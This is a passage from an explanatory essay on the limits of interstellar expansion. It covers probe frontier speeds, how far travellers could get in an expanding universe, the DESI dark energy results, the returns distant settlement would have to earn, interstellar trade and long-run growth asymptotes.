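where d is the length of each trip, v is the speed of the craft and T is the time needed to build and launch the next one. If trips are 10 light-years long and each stop takes 1,000 years, the time Barlow estimates for a probe to copy itself, craft that fly at 10% of light speed produce a frontier that moves at 0.9%. Craft that flew at light speed would raise that only to 1%. Faster engines are almost useless here, because the settlers spend nearly all their time building.

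Longer trips would speed up expansion much more. With trips of 100 light-years, the frontier would move at 5% of light speed with the slower craft and 9% with the faster. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, craft launch directly at distant targets, which avoids most of the stops.

The shape of the galaxy lowers growth further. Most of the Milky Way's stars lie in a disc about 100,000 light-years across but only about 1,000 thick. Once settlers have reached the top and bottom of the disc, they can find new stars only by spreading outwards along it, so the number of stars they have reached rises with the square of time instead of the cube. Growth is then about 2 ÷ t a year, or 0.02% after 10,000 years, although it would rise for a while as they reached the crowded centre of the galaxy.

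Settlers travelling at light speed would reach the far edge of the Milky Way's disc in less than 80,000 years. Beyond it, they would find little except small satellite galaxies until they reached Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Growth after a million years would therefore be close to zero, below the geometric maximum of three parts per million a year. The cube rule would apply again only at distances of about 300 million light-years, over which galaxies are spread fairly evenly.

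### The edge of the reachable universe

The expansion of space limits how far beyond the nearest galaxies anyone could travel, however long they took. Gravity binds the Milky Way to 54 other galaxies in the Local Group, but everything outside the group is getting farther away. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how far anything leaving now could ever get.

Cosmologists describe the expansion with a scale factor, a(t), which is 1 today and 2 when the distances between groups of galaxies have doubled. They measure distance on a map that stretches along with space, so that galaxies stay roughly where they are on it. A light-year of travel in a universe twice as large covers only half a light-year on today's map. The farthest that light leaving now can go is therefore

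maximum distance = sum of (c ÷ a) over all future time

In the standard model of cosmology, the distances between widely separated galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. Measured in today's distances, light will then travel half as far in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before, so the total distance it can cover is finite. Ord calculates that light leaving now could reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light-years away. A sphere of that radius contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those that astronomers can observe.

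About three galaxies become unreachable every year, which is one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02% of the galaxies, and waiting a billion years would lose about 20%. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the craft even one part in 5 billion faster. After about 150 billion years, however, nobody could leave the Local Group.

According to Ord, the number of galaxies a craft can reach is proportional to the cube of its speed, so a craft limited to 10% of light speed could reach a thousandth as many as light could. This applies to craft that keep their speed, either by firing their engines or by stopping to launch again. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast and lose speed as space expands, so at low speeds they reach far fewer galaxies than they would under this rule.

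| Launch speed (light = 100%) | Farthest target, in light-years | Galaxies reached by coasting probes | Share of the 99% total | Share under the cube rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 3% | 13% |
| 80% | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 18% | 53% |
| 99% | 13.3 billion | 4.13 billion | 100% | 100% |

At low speeds, coasting halves the distance a probe can travel, which cuts the number of galaxies it can reach to an eighth. Stopping on the way would recover most of that loss. A 1,000-year stop would badly delay settlers moving between neighbouring stars, but it would add little to flights that last millions of years.

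Armstrong and Sandberg's total is lower than Ord's partly because they count only bright galaxies. Ord also notes that 98% of the matter in the region is dark matter or very thin gas between galaxies, and that people may never find a way to use either.

Settlers travelling at light speed would reach half of the available galaxies within 30 billion years, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion. The growth rate would then fall faster than 3 ÷ t, because hardly any galaxies would be left to reach.

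### What changing dark energy could do

These limits assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps the same density forever. Recent observations have cast some doubt on that.

Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *DESI DR2 Results II*, measured the universe's expansion using more than 14 million galaxies and quasars from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument. Sound waves in the early universe left a typical spacing between galaxies, which astronomers can use as a ruler. Combined with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the data favoured changing dark energy at 3.1 sigma. If dark energy were constant, a result at least that strong would occur by chance about once in 500 tries. Adding supernovae gave between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue. Physicists usually require 5 sigma to claim a discovery, and a hidden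 error in one of the data sets could produce the same signal.

Wang and Mota (2025), in *Did DESI DR2 truly reveal dynamical dark energy?*, argue that the DESI DR2 evidence for changing dark energy is not robust. They also find that if dark energy can change, no single data set proves that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and that matter will probably dominate the distant future.

The 2026 evidence on dark energy is mixed. In June, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) reported that the acceleration had survived a challenge. An August article in Space Daily, *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026), described a new result that moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. In September, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reported that a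 catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae again pointed to change. The final results of another large galaxy survey, covered in *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), do not quite fit the standard model either.

What this would mean for expansion depends on w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. Constant dark energy has a w of −1. Ord considers what would happen if w settled at other values:

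- **Between −1 and −1/3:** expansion keeps accelerating, and the number of reachable galaxies stays finite.
- **Above −1/3:** expansion stops accelerating, and travellers can reach any galaxy if they wait long enough.
- **Below −1:** expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, also mentions a remote possibility that the universe will collapse in a "Big Crunch".

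Fading dark energy would be the best case for growth, but even then growth would not stay exponential. In a universe dominated by matter, space keeps expanding while travellers cross it, and the number of galaxies they reach eventually rises only in proportion to time. The growth rate at time t would be about 1 ÷ t, lower than in a universe that did not expand. Ord adds that most matter may decay before anyone reaches it, and that settlers would eventually meet other civilisations expanding towards them. How dark energy behaves therefore affects whether total resources have a limit, but percentage growth falls towards zero in either case unless the universe ends first.

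### What a distant investment would have to earn

Physics limits how far people could spread, but someone would also have to pay for the expansion. A project 1,000 light-years away could send nothing home for at least 2,000 years, even if the settlers travelled at almost the speed of light. The money spent on it could have earned interest at home during that time.

| Distance in light-years | Shortest wait | Repayment needed at 2% interest | Repayment needed at 0.1% interest |
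|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 (Alpha Centauri) | 9 years | 1.2 times the cost | 1.01 times |
| 100 | 200 years | 52 times | 1.2 times |
| 1,000 | 2,000 years | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ times | 7 times |
| 50,000 | 100,000 years | 10⁸⁶⁰ times | 3 × 10⁴³ times |

A star gives off so much more energy than a probe takes to launch that a return of 10¹⁷ times the investment is less far-fetched than it looks. Launching one of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ joules, and a star like the Sun gives off nearly 7 trillion times that every year. At 2% interest, a permanent income is worth 50 times its yearly amount. If the settlers could beam all of the star's energy home, a probe travelling at 80% of light speed would break even at a distance of about 750 light-years.

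The estimate leaves out the time needed to build the collectors and assumes a joule keeps its value. But large energy losses would not change it much. If only a millionth of the energy reached home, the break-even distance would still be 440 light-years. With interest compounding at 2%, every extra 100 light-years raises the required return 86-fold, so investors might pay to settle the Sun's neighbourhood but not the whole galaxy.

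Interest rates would probably change as growth slowed. The savings model that Binder uses implies

interest rate = ρ + η × growth rate

where ρ measures impatience and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With Binder's η of 1.5, growth of 0.03% and no impatience at all, the interest rate would be 0.045%. The project 1,000 light-years away would then need to repay only about 2.5 times its cost. Impatience of just 1% a year would push that up to a billion times. Distant settlement therefore becomes a sensible investment only for very patient people whose economy has nearly stopped growing.

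### Trade between the stars

In a half-joking 1978 paper, *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, the economist Paul Krugman showed that merchants should calculate interest on their cargo by the planets' clocks, even though less time passes on a fast ship. This is because they could have invested the money on a planet instead. At 80% of light speed, a trip of 1,000 light-years takes 1,250 years by the planets' clocks but 750 on board. At 2% interest, the cargo must rise to 56 billion times its original value to match what the money would have earned, compared with only about 3 million times if interest were calculated by the ship's clock.

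Krugman also showed that competition would equalize interest rates on two planets that trade with each other if the planets are not moving relative to each other and investors can forecast prices perfectly. Stars in the same galaxy roughly meet the first condition, but distant galaxies do not, because the expansion of space is carrying them apart. Perfect price forecasts are implausible over a thousand years.

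Hardly any physical cargo would be worth the energy needed to send it, because settlers could make almost anything from the atoms they already had. Designs, discoveries and music would take much less energy to send, since they can travel as radio or laser signals.

Shared ideas could add to growth, because more stars could support more researchers. If the number of researchers rose with the cube of time, the earlier research formula, with the American estimate, would give productivity growth of about 1.3 ÷ t. Total growth would rise from 3 ÷ t to 4.3 ÷ t, or 0.043% a year after 10,000 years. This estimate leaves out the centuries or millennia each discovery would take to reach other settlements.

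### Who would go without a return

People may settle other stars for reasons other than repaying investors at home. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson argued that competition would eventually determine how frontier settlers behaved. Whoever reaches a new star first can launch the next wave from it. After many rounds, the settlers at the frontier would be descendants of those who spread fastest, even if most of the original civilisation preferred to stay at home. They would tend to use up local resources launching more craft, leaving less for anyone who came later.

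This gives expansion a motive that remains even when interest rates are high. It also means the number of stars settled could be a poor measure of how much output expansion adds, since a star system stripped to build launchers might support very little else. Armstrong and Sandberg's design makes such a race less likely, because one developed star system could launch probes directly at every target and still have almost all its resources.

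Distance affects motives too. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates which settlements could ever send a message home. A craft uses up part of the 16.6 billion light-years that light can still cover, and its message has to travel within what is left. If a civilisation expands at a fraction v of light speed, the share of its final volume that can report back is

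1 ÷ (1 + v)³

This is half at 26% of light speed, 17% at 80%, and an eighth close to light speed. A civilisation that wanted resources only for its home galaxy would gain nothing from settling others. But expansion would continue if each settlement had its own reasons to go to the next galaxy, even if goals had changed completely since the first launch. Olson compares this to caring about distant descendants one will never meet.

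### Whether the settlements would be one economy

Settlements around stars within a few dozen light-years of each other could trade designs and honour long contracts, much as European merchants once traded with Asia despite waiting years for news. Across the galaxy, an order and its reply could take 100,000 years or more, so prices in one place could not respond to a shortage in another until long after the shortage had ended.

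Galaxies in different groups can exchange only a limited number of messages, because the expansion of space will eventually prevent anything that happens in one group from affecting the others. Olson finds that the Milky Way could exchange at most about 2,770 messages, counting both directions, with the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, and at most about 70 with the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away.

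One could still, in principle, add up the energy that all these settlements used, but adding up their real output would make little sense, because they would be separate economies with a shared origin but no common prices.

### A rough asymptote

The total energy that settlers collect would level off only after tens of billions of years, as they ran out of galaxies they could reach. At light speed, they would add about 1,100 stars in year 150 and four times as many in year 300.

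Growth looks very different when measured in orders of magnitude.

| Region | Starlight compared with the Sun's | Years of 2% growth this could support | Time needed at light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 150 light-years | 55,000 times | 550 | 150 years |
| The Milky Way | 10¹¹ times | 1,280 | almost 80,000 years |
| Everything light can still reach | 10²⁰ times | 2,330 | 100 billion years for 99% |

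The Milky Way and reachable universe rows use Ord's estimates. At 2% growth a year, going from the Sun's full output to that of the whole reachable universe would take only about 800 years longer than going from present energy use to the Sun's full output. But travelling to all of the reachable universe would take far longer than the universe has existed. Burning matter faster than stars do would extend growth only for a time.

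"Rough asymptote" therefore fairly describes output after a civilisation has reached the limit of the Sun's energy, as long as the technology for using energy has matured too. On a chart where each step up is a factor of ten, output would climb steeply for another century or two if craft could travel at nearly the speed of light, and then level off almost completely. With slower craft, it would start to level off sooner.

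Growth in income per person could be even slower. If each new star fills with new people who live as well as those at home, total output rises but income per person stays the same.
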